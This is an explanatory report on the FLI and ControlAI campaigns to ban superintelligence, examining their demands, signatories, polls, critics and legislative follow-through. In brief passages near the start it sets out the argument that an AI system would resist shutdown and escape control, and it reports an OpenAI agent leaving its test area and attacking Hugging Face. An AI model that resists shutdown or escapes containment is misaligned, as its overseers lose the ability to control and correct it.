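# Campaigns to prohibit superintelligence among legislators and public figures

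## What the campaigns ask for, who runs them and how a signature can be tested

Superintelligence means AI that would outperform all humans at most or all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built such a system, but several leading AI companies have said they intend to. Since late 2024, campaign groups have asked legislators and public figures to put their names to legal limits on it. The two main efforts are the Statement on Superintelligence, which the US nonprofit Future of Life Institute (FLI) published in October 2025, and the briefings that the UK-based group ControlAI gives to lawmakers, first in Westminster and later in Canada, Germany and the United States. Both groups have gathered many names, but it is much less clear whether those names amount to lasting political commitments.

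The campaigns arise from a fear that people will lose control of AI. Engineers train a modern AI model on data and then test what it does, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, so they cannot fully predict it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have long warned that this becomes dangerous once AI can do AI research. A system could then design a more capable successor, which could design another, with people playing a smaller part each time (recursive self-improvement). A system with almost any goal would also have a reason to prevent its own shutdown, since it cannot reach the goal once switched off. If it plans and persuades better than its overseers, it might succeed. The worst outcome on this account is the death of all humans, and the chance of that happening is called extinction risk.

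AI systems weaker than a superintelligence have already escaped containment. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* that an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, left its secure test area in July 2026 and attacked the AI startup Hugging Face, reportedly a week before OpenAI noticed. The incident is evidence about today's safeguards, but it does not settle whether a superintelligence would turn against people. Critics such as the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru regard extinction scenarios as a distraction from harms AI already causes.

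### Four demands

The campaigns have signed people up to four different demands, and a supporter of one may well oppose another. Press reports often merge them into one call to rein in AI.

The campaigns' mildest request is to acknowledge extinction risk. A signatory agrees that the danger is real and deserves attention, but does not commit to any particular law.

UK parliamentarians have signed ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, in which they note that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, declare that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and urge the UK to deliver its promised "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Binding regulation means legally enforceable duties on AI developers, such as submitting a model for safety tests before release. The signatories do not ask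 for a ban, so a government could meet their request in full with testing and reporting rules and still leave companies that complied free to build superintelligence.

A conditional prohibition is a ban that stays in force until stated conditions hold. The signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* want the development of superintelligence prohibited until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The statement doesn't specify who would judge whether either condition holds. Such a ban might therefore last for generations, or a government that favors development might lift it on the advice of a panel chosen to approve it.

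In September 2026, US senator Bernie Sanders and congressman Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. The bill, described in Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, would also pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had established safety rules.

Ahmed writes that more than 125 UK lawmakers back a campaign for the government to formally recognise superintelligence as a security threat. That is close to one sentence of the text they signed, but such recognition is not among the text's demands. Baroness Berger, the former Labour MP whom Ahmed interviewed, wants that recognition too, along with guardrails and heavy investment in British AI.

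ControlAI's own material adds to the confusion. Its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, lists the same 125-plus supporters beneath a call to prohibit superintelligence. Another page invites members of the public to write to their MPs and ask for a prohibition, but the statement offered to MPs is milder. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an evaluation on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the UK request as public support for binding regulation, which matches the wording of the signed statement. Counting all 125 as supporters of a ban is therefore an overcount, although some of them have since supported one.

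The groups also define superintelligence differently. FLI defines it as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, while ControlAI defines it as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". The difference matters much more in a statute than in a petition, because a model kept in a laboratory with no access to the outside world could meet FLI's definition but arguably not ControlAI's.

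### The two organisations

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was founded in May 2014, with a launch event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to its *Our history*. FLI's *Our people* shows that its five founders still make up the board. The cosmologist Max Tegmark is chair, and the physicist Anthony Aguirre is president and chief executive. The others are Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, Victoria Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark.

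Elon Musk paid for the first research grants from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Its largest donor by far is the programmer Vitalik Buterin, who gave cryptocurrency worth about $665 million in 2021. According to FLI's *Finances*, Buterin has no role in its decisions, and FLI takes no money from governments, large technology companies or companies trying to build human-level AI. It spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million on grants to charities and $5.8 million on media and outreach. Because FLI did little fundraising that year, most of the money came from its reserves, which can sustain a long campaign even if it wins nothing.

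ControlAI, which Andrea Miotti founded and runs, is smaller and more recent. According to its *About Us* page, it is a private company limited by guarantee in the UK, a common structure for British nonprofits, and a 501(c)(4) in the US, a type of nonprofit that may lobby. It drafts bills as well as collecting signatures.

ControlAI's funding is less well documented. TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* names Tallinn as a backer. The Bundestag lobby register (2026), where organisations that lobby the German parliament must disclose their donors, has an entry with ControlAI's e-mail address, Miotti's name and an office in Washington. The entry lists one large donor for February to December 2025, Secure Future Research, which gave between €110,001 and €120,000 without conditions. This was nearly all of the donations listed. It seems too little to pay for campaigns in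 four countries, so it is probably only part of the group's income.

The two campaigns are not independent. Tallinn has given money to both and sits on FLI's board, and Aguirre endorses ControlAI on its home page. A person who appears on both lists is one supporter reached by two allied groups.

### The letters that came before

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has used open letters since 2015. *FLI Open Letters* lists more than a dozen, on subjects from autonomous weapons to nuclear war. The most famous, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, came out on 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. It asked all AI labs to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree quickly. It drew 31,810 signatures. Within days, FLI had to explain in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that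 the letter did not call for a halt to all AI research or to products already on the market.

No company paused, and a year later Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had if anything sped up. The article also pointed to what governments had done since the letter: President Biden's executive order on AI, the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries promised to cooperate on AI safety, and the European Parliament's vote for the EU AI Act. It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused. The European Commission had already proposed the AI Act in 2021. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

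The signatories also went in different directions. Musk signed and then launched an AI company, which the Future of Life Institute now says it refuses donations from. Ian Hogarth, an investor who signed, later chaired the UK government taskforce that became the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another US nonprofit, published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It called for no specific action, so almost anyone could sign it. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who continued to build larger models. Rishi Sunak, then the UK prime minister, wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this", and that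 November he hosted the summit that produced the Bletchley Declaration. ControlAI's statement for parliamentarians opens with a paraphrase of the Statement on AI Risk, and Lord Fairfax of Cameron signed both.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines followed on 22 September 2025, when the Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa announced it at the UN General Assembly. More than 200 politicians and scientists asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and how to verify and enforce those limits. They suggested candidates, such as autonomous self-replication and control of nuclear weapons, but did not settle on a list. Within days Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". A month later FLI published its narrower but stricter statement, which called for a prohibition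 on developing superintelligence.

### What a supporter in Parliament can do

After signing, a UK legislator has several further steps available, and they differ greatly in cost.

Most MPs are backbenchers, who hold no government or opposition front-bench post. Ministers must defend government policy in public, so a campaign at odds with that policy recruits mainly backbenchers and can lose their support if they become ministers. Peers, the members of the House of Lords, do not face election. ControlAI's list also includes members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, who have no vote in the Westminster Parliament.

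Each party has whips, colleagues whose job is to make members vote the party line. "The whip" also means the voting instruction and membership of the parliamentary party, which a serious rebel can lose. Signing a campaign statement carries no such risk, because no vote follows from it. Nor does signing an early day motion, a short written motion that MPs use to register an opinion and that the Commons almost never debates.

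An amendment takes more effort. A member tables one by submitting a change to the text of a bill, and others can add their names. Many amendments never reach a vote, because in the Commons the Speaker or a committee chair chooses which ones to take, and the sponsor often withdraws after hearing the minister's reply. Only a formal vote, called a division, records who voted for and against. Ten names on a tabled amendment show that ten members support it, but not how the rest of the House would have voted.

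A parliamentarian who is not a minister can also introduce a bill, known as a private member's bill. An MP's best chance is the ballot held each session, whose winners get priority on the few Fridays the Commons sets aside for these bills. An MP who misses out can present a bill without a speech or use the Ten Minute Rule, under which the MP speaks for up to ten minutes, one opponent may reply for as long, and the House decides whether to allow the bill in. Introduction counts as the first reading and involves no debate on the text. The bill's principle is first debated at the second reading. Most bills from outside the ballot never get that far, because they are at the back of the Friday queue and a single MP's objection can block a bill once debating time has run out. Few private members' bills become law without the government's help.

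### Testing a signature

A durable commitment is support that leads to something more than the signature. The same four questions can help identify it in every country.

*Did the signatory act again?* Alex Sobel, a Labour MP on ControlAI's list, clearly did when he introduced a private member's bill to ban superintelligence in September 2026. Signing another letter counts for less. The historian Yuval Noah Harari signed the pause letter, the red lines call and FLI's statement, and now endorses ControlAI. This is good evidence of a steady opinion, but each signature takes about as little effort as the one before.

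*Did the signatory accept a stronger demand?* Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary, signed ControlAI's call for binding regulation. Browne (2026) then went further in a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI, arguing that all governments should in principle be able to agree on a prohibition. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel's bill. That total doesn't show how many of them had earlier signed for regulation. Finding that out requires comparing the names.

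*Did the support survive a change of office or party line?* This is the hardest question to answer, because few backbenchers sign and then become ministers, and few members sign and then see their party oppose the demand. Viscount Camrose, whom ControlAI presents as a former minister for AI, signed after leaving office, since the Conservatives lost power in July 2024 and ControlAI began its briefings that November. His signature therefore doesn't show what he would have done as a minister. Britain's change of prime minister in 2026 could produce better cases. The question hardly applies to actors or scientists.

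*Did anything enter law or government policy?* The government rejected Sobel's ban in September 2026, calling it the wrong approach, Stan reports. When a government does adopt new rules, the result needs more careful interpretation. It may adopt testing rules, which meet the call for binding regulation, while refusing any prohibition. It may also have planned the rules before anyone signed, as the European Commission had with the AI Act.

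## The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence and its signatories

FLI released the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. Bloomberg Law published *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) at 4:01 UTC that morning, which confirms the date. However, FLI's website now gives September 2025 in one place and March 2026 in another.

### What the 30 words commit a signatory to

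The 30-word statement calls for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would stay in place until there is "strong public buy-in" and most scientists agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably". The Future of Life Institute placed a preamble above the statement that defines superintelligence and lists feared harms, from economic obsolescence to human extinction. The stated aim was to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures "oppose a rush to superintelligence". TIME reports that the organisers kept the text minimal to attract a diverse set of signatories. Much of the statement's vagueness was therefore deliberate, and anyone turning it into law would have to settle the details.

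The ban would apply to development, so a company could not build a superintelligence even to study it in a secure facility. Drug law is less strict, since a manufacturer may make a new drug and, with permission, test it on volunteers before a regulator approves it for sale.

FLI's descriptions of superintelligence differ. The preamble's threshold is "essentially all cognitive tasks", whereas in the launch release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), an AI need only outperform all humans at "most" of them. An AI that beat everyone at science, law and programming but negotiated poorly might be prohibited under the release's wording but not the preamble's.

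The condition about scientists requires them to agree that superintelligence *will be* built safely, which is stricter than agreeing that it *can be*. Even if researchers found a reliable method of control, a company in a hurry might skip it, so a scientist could accept the method and still not agree that superintelligence will be built safely. FLI also didn't specify whose agreement counts. Many of the people who know most about frontier AI work for the companies that would profit from lifting the ban, so excluding them would remove a conflict of interest but also a lot of expertise.

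Max Tegmark, FLI's chair, debated Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. According to Shapira's transcript, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Tegmark wanted independent experts with no money at stake to judge each company's evidence, as they do for new medicines. That would answer the question about safety, but not whether the public had agreed.

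Public buy-in could mean a majority in opinion polls, a referendum or a vote in an elected legislature, and the public could be that of one country or the whole world. Even if scientists and the public were both persuaded, a government would have no duty to lift the ban, because the statement sets only minimum conditions for lifting it.

FLI did not address the statement to any particular government. Tegmark told O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, that the aim was to stigmatise the race "to the point where the U.S. government just steps in". Anthony Aguirre, FLI's chief executive, told TIME that regulation was necessary and that American and Chinese companies were competing to be first. An American law would not by itself stop a company in China, and the statement does not mention a treaty.

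Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the best-known signatories, denied that the statement was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that, according to its own developers, might well cause human extinction. This is partly right. The prohibition has no fixed term and could end once developers met its conditions, much as governments license aircraft or drugs. But the text uses the word "prohibition", and it also requires public buy-in, which is not a safety measure. A company that had satisfied every scientist would still have to stop if most people disliked the idea. Russell's description therefore fits a licensing law better than it fits the statement, which reads plainly as a conditional ban.

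The difference matters when judging later whether signatories have kept their commitments. A politician who signed on Russell's reading has agreed to safety tests, while one who signed on the plain reading has agreed to halt a line of research. Either could vote against a bill based on the other reading and claim to have been consistent.

### Who signed

FLI recruited its first signatories from groups that rarely sign anything together. The names below come mainly from Hardin and FLI's newsletter at the end of that month, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*.

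| Group | Prominent signatories |
|---|---|
| AI scientists | Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's top prize; Stuart Russell |
| National security | Mike Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama; Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser; Jon Wolfsthal, a former National Security Council official |
| American right | Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist; Glenn Beck, a conservative broadcaster |
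| Left and centre | Mary Robinson, former president of Ireland; Joe Crowley, a former Democratic congressman |
| Religion | Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI; the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim |
| Business | Steve Wozniak, co-founder of Apple; Richard Branson, founder of Virgin |
| Entertainment and public life | Prince Harry and Meghan, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex; Stephen Fry; Joseph Gordon-Levitt; will.i.am; Kate Bush |

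The launch list also had five Nobel laureates, and FLI counted eight by the end of October.

The names on the right were the surprise, and O'Brien describes them as an attempt to reach Trump's supporters while the White House was working to reduce limits on AI. Moore had been one of Trump's earliest evangelical backers. The administration was unmoved. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had recently dismissed existential risk from AI, and David Sacks, who led Trump's AI policy, had accused an Anthropic executive of fear-mongering. (Transformer disclosed that FLI gives money to its publisher.)

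The signatories gave different reasons for supporting the statement. Wolfsthal worried about a technology that could escape human control. Moore thought creating such machines was immoral as well as dangerous. Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that grooms children and sells advertisements. A government could address that complaint by regulating today's chatbots without restricting superintelligence, so someone who shares it may well be satisfied with a much narrower law.

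Few of the famous signatories were serving legislators. O'Brien mentions "several British and European parliamentarians" without naming them. FLI's newsletter lists seven former members of Congress and no serving one. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (who writes as TheZvi and also signed), lists one serving member among the signers, Don Beyer, a Democrat from Virginia. Beyer commented that developers and policymakers must consider the danger "raised by these leading thinkers", which sounds more like praise from outside than the words of a signatory. On this evidence, at most one sitting member of Congress signed, and quite possibly none did. Former admirals and advisers can lend the campaign respectability, but it will eventually need serving legislators to introduce a law.

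The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign, although Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all signed the 2023 Statement on AI Risk. They were willing to sign a warning, but not to ask for a law that would stop their own work. Tegmark told O'Brien that FLI had written to the chief executives of every major American developer without expecting them to agree, because they feel an "irresistible pressure to keep going". Gizmodo noticed that FLI still quoted some industry figures on the statement's website, though they had not signed it.

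Some employees of AI companies signed the statement. On launch day TIME found one serving member of OpenAI's technical staff on the list, Leo Gao. By the end of October FLI reported signatures from researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but did not give a number. Aguirre had predicted this, telling TIME that people already held these beliefs but lacked the freedom "to state their beliefs out loud". Employees take a professional risk by signing, so their signatures are arguably better evidence of conviction than those of most of the celebrities.

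### From 700 names to 134,000

Reports from launch day give different totals for the number of signatories because it was rising while journalists wrote. TIME and the news agency AFP, in *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), reported more than 700. Fortune (2025) reported over 1,000 and The Daily Beast over 2,000. By the end of the day, FLI was announcing more than 15,000.

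FLI gathered the first hundreds of signatures before publication, and nearly everyone afterwards signed through a form on a public website. The total passed 29,000 within days, according to the conservative group Turning Point USA, and 50,000 by the time the Center for AI Safety wrote about the statement in its newsletter. At the end of October, FLI put the total at "almost 65,000", under a headline that rounded it up to "over 65,000". A later version of the statement's website showed 71,390, of which 5,000 came from an identical petition by the campaign group Ekō.

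FLI's list of open letters now shows 134,015 signatures for the statement. The list also includes a document from March 2026, so the count dates from then or later. Nearly half of the signatures therefore came in the first ten days, and the rest took months. This pattern is usual for petitions that spread through news coverage, and it is a poor sign for anyone hoping the signatures would grow into a movement on their own.

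The Future of Life Institute confirms every signatory's e-mail address, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a staff member review each entry. It marks a signature as "verified" only after contacting the person directly or finding a public declaration. Most of the 134,015 signatories are thus members of the public who filled in a form and clicked a link. The total is about four times that of the institute's 2023 pause letter, but the signatures come from around the world, whereas a petition to the UK Parliament needs 100,000 from British citizens and residents alone before MPs will consider a debate.

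### The poll and the 95% claim

FLI released an opinion poll alongside the statement to show that the public agreed with its famous signatories. The firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults by text message and through an online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025, and weighted the answers to match the population. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points.

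Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", meaning systems that significantly exceed the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks. The description included examples, such as AI that designs better AI, and a warning that the step from expert-level to superhuman systems might take only months or weeks. It ended with the statement that supporters expected "enormous benefits" and critics feared "extreme risks". Respondents also rated a list of reasons for and against developing superhuman AI. For instance, 67% thought that solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop it, and 66% thought that potential human extinction was a good reason not to.

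FLI publicised three results from this survey, and they measure different things.

The 64% is the share who thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, or only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe. Transformer gives the split: 30% said never and 34% said only after confirmation. This is the closest match to the statement, although the option said nothing about public buy-in, and the 30% wanted something stricter than FLI was asking for. (By coincidence, 64% also supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI in a separate question.)

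The 73% figure measures support for slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, not for a ban. Respondents could back several approaches at once, and many did. Regulating AI like pharmaceuticals and regulating it like software were both among the most popular, although the first would be far stricter.

FLI's account of the 5% figure differs from the survey. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) first describes the 5% as the share who support "fast, unregulated development" and later as the share who want the technology developed "as quickly as possible". FLI presents only the second phrase as a quoted survey answer. Tegmark then subtracted the 5% from 100 and announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He repeated the 95% figure in the debate with Ball.

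The survey doesn't support Tegmark's figure of 95% opposition to a race. Bryson Gillette classed 64% of respondents as "not bought in" to superhuman AI under current conditions, 16% as "ambiguous" and 16% as "bought in", which leaves about 4% unsure. The bought-in group consisted of 5% who wanted the fastest possible development and 11% who were happy for companies to develop it through normal business processes. Companies more or less follow those processes now, and they include competition. Tegmark's 95% includes that 11%, along with everyone who was ambiguous or unsure.

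Another answer in the same survey suggests that the 5% figure is unreliable. When asked to rate approaches to advanced AI, 39% of the respondents who knew least about AI's current abilities supported unrestricted development, as did 52% of those who work in AI. The least knowledgeable group was 15% of the sample, so its supporters of unrestricted development alone would make up about 6% of all respondents. The majority against such development is large even without FLI's inflation. A fair summary is that, after a short briefing, roughly two thirds of Americans opposed building superhuman AI without proof of safety, while about one in six would let it go ahead.

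The survey also hints at who the public would want as a judge. International scientific organisations came first, national regulators a close second, and the companies developing AI fourth. But only 23% of respondents expected anyone or anything to prevent superhuman AI, and 67% thought it would be built, so many Americans evidently favour a restriction they don't expect to get. Agreement in a survey also doesn't show how much people care. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible worries about AI, below jobs and human relationships.

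### Objections to the wording

Ball attacked the statement the day it came out, mostly for its wording. Ball wrote that a real policy based on it "would not feel nice to sign", and argued that signatories were endorsing a pleasant abstraction while leaving out the institution needed to enforce it.

One difficulty with a ban is that a statute would have to define superintelligence, and Ball expected any such definition to cover systems that people want. In the debate, Ball described an AI that had solved the great open problems of mathematics, sped up several sciences and become a better lawyer and programmer than any human. A loosely drafted ban would make such a system illegal, though Ball expected one by about 2030 and saw no reason to think it would be dangerous.

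Ball's other main objection was to the conditions for lifting the ban. To find out whether a superintelligence is safe, researchers would have to build at least large parts of one and test it under confinement, but the statement would prohibit that development. If a government exempted an approved group, that group would have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world, which Ball also considered dangerous. Ball said that a flat "we shouldn't do this ever" would have drawn no protest, but the promise to wait for proof seemed unworkable to him.

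This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed the statement. He had assumed that FLI added the conditions as a concession to people like Ball. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed with Ball and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter. That description was inaccurate, since the statement does not cover ordinary AI. Mowshowitz pointed out that Krishnan did not expect even human-level AI soon, in which case a ban on superintelligence would stop nothing for years.

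A reader of Mowshowitz's article made the simpler objection that a ban requiring strong public buy-in might never end, because new technologies from the printing press to the mobile phone have met with public alarm. This history is somewhat inaccurate, since people adopted mobile phones very quickly, but they did so after they could buy one. Nobody can try a superintelligence while its development is illegal, so the public would have to approve it on the word of experts.

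The statement's defenders mostly replied that it was never meant to be a bill. The blogger Scott Alexander argued that people can usefully declare a goal first and work out the means later, and asked why even the version Ball feared would be worse than doing nothing. Tegmark compared the statement to the campaign against child labour, whose supporters rightly demanded a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to implement. This seems right, but it doesn't refute the comparison, because reformers eventually had to choose an age, just as somebody would have to choose a definition of superintelligence.

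In the debate, Tegmark offered a way to avoid that choice, saying, "I don't think it requires defining superintelligence at all." He proposed that a government set safety standards for powerful AI and require companies to show that their systems meet them. His example was thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. Regulators responded by making companies measure all of a drug's side effects and persuade independent experts that the benefits were greater, rather than by banning drugs that cause missing limbs, because the next drug might damage the kidneys. An AI company would likewise have to show that its system would not help terrorists make biological weapons, or escape control and overthrow the government. Tegmark also cited nuclear regulation, under which, by his account, a company may not start building a reactor until it has calculated that the risk of a meltdown is below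 one in 10,000 years.

Ball noted that this was a licensing system and no longer a ban on superintelligence, and he doubted that it would work well either. Aviation regulators check details such as the chemistry of a turbine blade, without requiring proof that the plane will never crash. A general-purpose AI has no comparable list of parts to check, so its regulator would need very wide powers. Industries that feared competition from AI could then use those powers to block it, for example by demanding proof that a model would not eliminate jobs.

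Tegmark's proposal answers the objection about definitions, but it changes the demand. A regulator of this kind would examine many systems that are nowhere near superintelligence, and it would approve or reject them on expert advice, without giving the public a separate say. Tegmark, who chairs the organisation behind the statement, told Ball that "the way to write a law is not to define superintelligence and ban it". Since he would not write the statement into law as it stands, it is hard to fault a legislator who signed it for supporting something milder.

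### FLI's campaigns after the statement

FLI's next large campaign was milder. On 9 February 2026 it launched Protect What's Human (Hardin, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, 2026), with a budget of up to $8 million, more than FLI had spent on all its media and outreach in 2025. The advertisements ran first in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, and praised the hands that "built America" over machines that take no pride in their work. FLI's announcement called for "common-sense safety standards" and focused on jobs, children and relationships. It did not mention superintelligence or a prohibition.

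In North Carolina alone, FLI was spending $1.2 million on television, streaming and online advertisements meant to persuade state lawmakers, according to Cardinal & Pine (2026). The message makes sense if the Seismic Foundation is right about what worries people. It also suits state lawmakers, since several of these states were considering rules on AI and a state legislature is better placed to regulate chatbots than to stop a global race. A month later, Governor Ron DeSantis directed Florida's agencies to work with FLI on two projects far from the subject of superintelligence: a training course for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions.

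FLI and its allies called for the prohibition again in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which they drafted at a series of workshops and ratified in New Orleans. FLI announced it on 4 March 2026 in Hardin's *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (2026). Under one of the declaration's 33 principles, superintelligence "should be prohibited" until scientists broadly agree that it "can be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The change from the October statement's "will be" to "can be" makes the test easier to pass, since a known safe method would now be enough. Other principles would require off-switches, deny legal personhood to AI and impose criminal penalties on executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. Another would forbid AI systems designed to improve themselves autonomously, and might restrict AI companies sooner than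 the clause on superintelligence.

Unlike the statement, the declaration had the backing of organisations with members and lobbyists, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the technology institute of the union federation AFL-CIO, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and ControlAI. Ben Cumming, FLI's head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that this "is the only issue where you've got Steve Bannon and Ralph Nader" on the same side. But a union that endorses 33 principles may care about only a few of them. The teachers' federation has obvious reasons to want rules on AI and children, and its signature is weak evidence of how hard it would fight for a ban on superintelligence.

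A second poll accompanied the declaration. In February 2026, FLI had 1,004 likely voters surveyed online, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. According to Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), 69% agreed that superintelligence should be prohibited until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely and controllably and there is strong public support, while 9% disagreed. This question matches the statement's demand almost word for word, so the poll is better evidence of support for the statement than the 2025 survey. However, respondents only rated their agreement with a principle, and the question didn't mention possible drawbacks of a ban, such as delayed medical research or a lead for China.

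Elsewhere in the poll, 80% of respondents preferred a vision of AI with human control, protections for children and accountable companies to one with fast progress and few rules. This result is hard to interpret because the first description combines so many attractive things. The rise from 64% to 69% isn't evidence of a trend, because the two surveys asked different questions of different populations.

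By the autumn FLI was pressing governments and companies more directly. When world leaders at the UN called for restraint in the superintelligence race that September, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination but wrote that the situation required "practical solutions". In November FLI publicised a joint condemnation of Anthropic for racing towards recursive self-improvement (*Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement*, 2026), which was a more confrontational tactic than asking the company's chief executive to sign a letter.

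### What the signatories did next

Bannon has done the most of the famous political signatories. After signing the statement he endorsed the declaration, and in mid-September 2026 he spoke in Washington at the Pro-Human Assembly, which FLI lists among its projects. Senator Bernie Sanders, who was preparing a bill to ban superintelligence, spoke there too. *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* (Barrett, 2026) reports that both men argued that unchecked AI is dangerous and that Washington is moving too slowly. They disagreed on related issues and offered "competing visions", according to One News Page's *Sanders and Bannon call for AI curbs at pro-human summit* (2026). Bannon's appearance therefore doesn't amount to an endorsement of Sanders' bill, but it does show that he has stayed interested for most of a year, in public and against the wishes of a president he supports.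 He holds no office, so he can press Republicans in Congress only from outside.

Rice also endorsed the declaration, as did Beck, Branson, Bengio, Russell, Moore, Kim and Gordon-Levitt. They backed the prohibition twice in five months, the second time as part of a longer and more detailed programme. No further action by Rice on the prohibition is known. That is a modest record for a former national security adviser, who could presumably get a meeting with almost any Democrat in Congress.

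Hinton's and Prince Harry's actions since signing are harder to trace. FLI's announcement of the declaration names neither of them. Hinton was warning the public about AI long before the statement, so another interview or speech on the dangers would not show that signing had changed anything, and no later step by him towards the prohibition itself has come to light. Much of the coverage in October 2025 led with Prince Harry and Meghan, and the prince's message about steering wisely was reported worldwide, but neither he nor Meghan appears to have campaigned for the ban since.

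## ControlAI's briefings and the statement signed by UK parliamentarians

ControlAI's staff first met UK parliamentarians in September 2024, a year before FLI's statement, and began contacting them systematically that November.

### The Direct Institutional Plan

ControlAI calls its method the Direct Institutional Plan. The group writes policies against superintelligence and capabilities that could lead to it. It then explains the danger to everyone involved in making law, including civil servants and journalists, and asks each of them to take a public position. The approach resembles lobbying in other fields. In *The Direct Institutional Plan*, ControlAI calls it "simple, obvious even" and complains that nobody had genuinely tried it.

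ControlAI wants governments to ban the deliberate development of superintelligence and to prohibit precursors such as automated AI research and hacking. The rules on precursors matter because a ban on deliberate development might not cover a company that built superintelligence by accident. Before running a system, a company would have to show that the system will not use a forbidden capability, and advanced development would need a licence. Countries would pass these rules at home and then press for a treaty.

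ControlAI piloted its campaign with British parliamentarians, and more than 20 of them backed it in under three months. They signed only a four-sentence statement asking for binding regulation and did not endorse the policies above.

### From a cold e-mail to parliamentary action

Leticia García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with UK parliamentarians, started by looking for members with a known interest in AI, but this was slow. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she writes that messaging members without prior contact worked better than expected, as long as the staff kept following up. Nobody got angry about the reminders, and a few people were grateful for them. At the end of each meeting, the staff try to ask which colleague they should see next.

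A briefing takes about 45 minutes, usually with two ControlAI staff. García Martínez recommends raising extinction through the 2023 Statement on AI Risk and handing over the list of people who signed it. A campaigner who just asserts that AI could wipe out humanity will be asked how, and has little authority to answer. When listeners learn that Nobel laureates and the heads of the AI companies have said it, they want to know what worries the signatories. The staff can then explain that engineers grow AI systems more than they build them, and that bridges, medicines and aircraft all need proof of safety before anyone uses them.

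ControlAI then asks parliamentarians to sign the statement. It lists those who agree by name on its website, often with a photograph. It next hopes they will speak out publicly, such as in an article or a speech, and finally take action in Parliament. Parliamentary lawyers helped ControlAI write a full bill on frontier AI, which it presented to Downing Street and offers to any member willing to introduce it.

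García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, counts more than 150 ControlAI meetings up to February 2026, of which 140 were first briefings. Only about one in fifteen was a follow-up, where a supporter's next steps could be planned. Some supporters have still done a lot. Alex Sobel tabled an amendment on emergency shutdown powers that March, and more than 70 MPs and peers backed his bill to ban superintelligence in September.

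### What the staff learned

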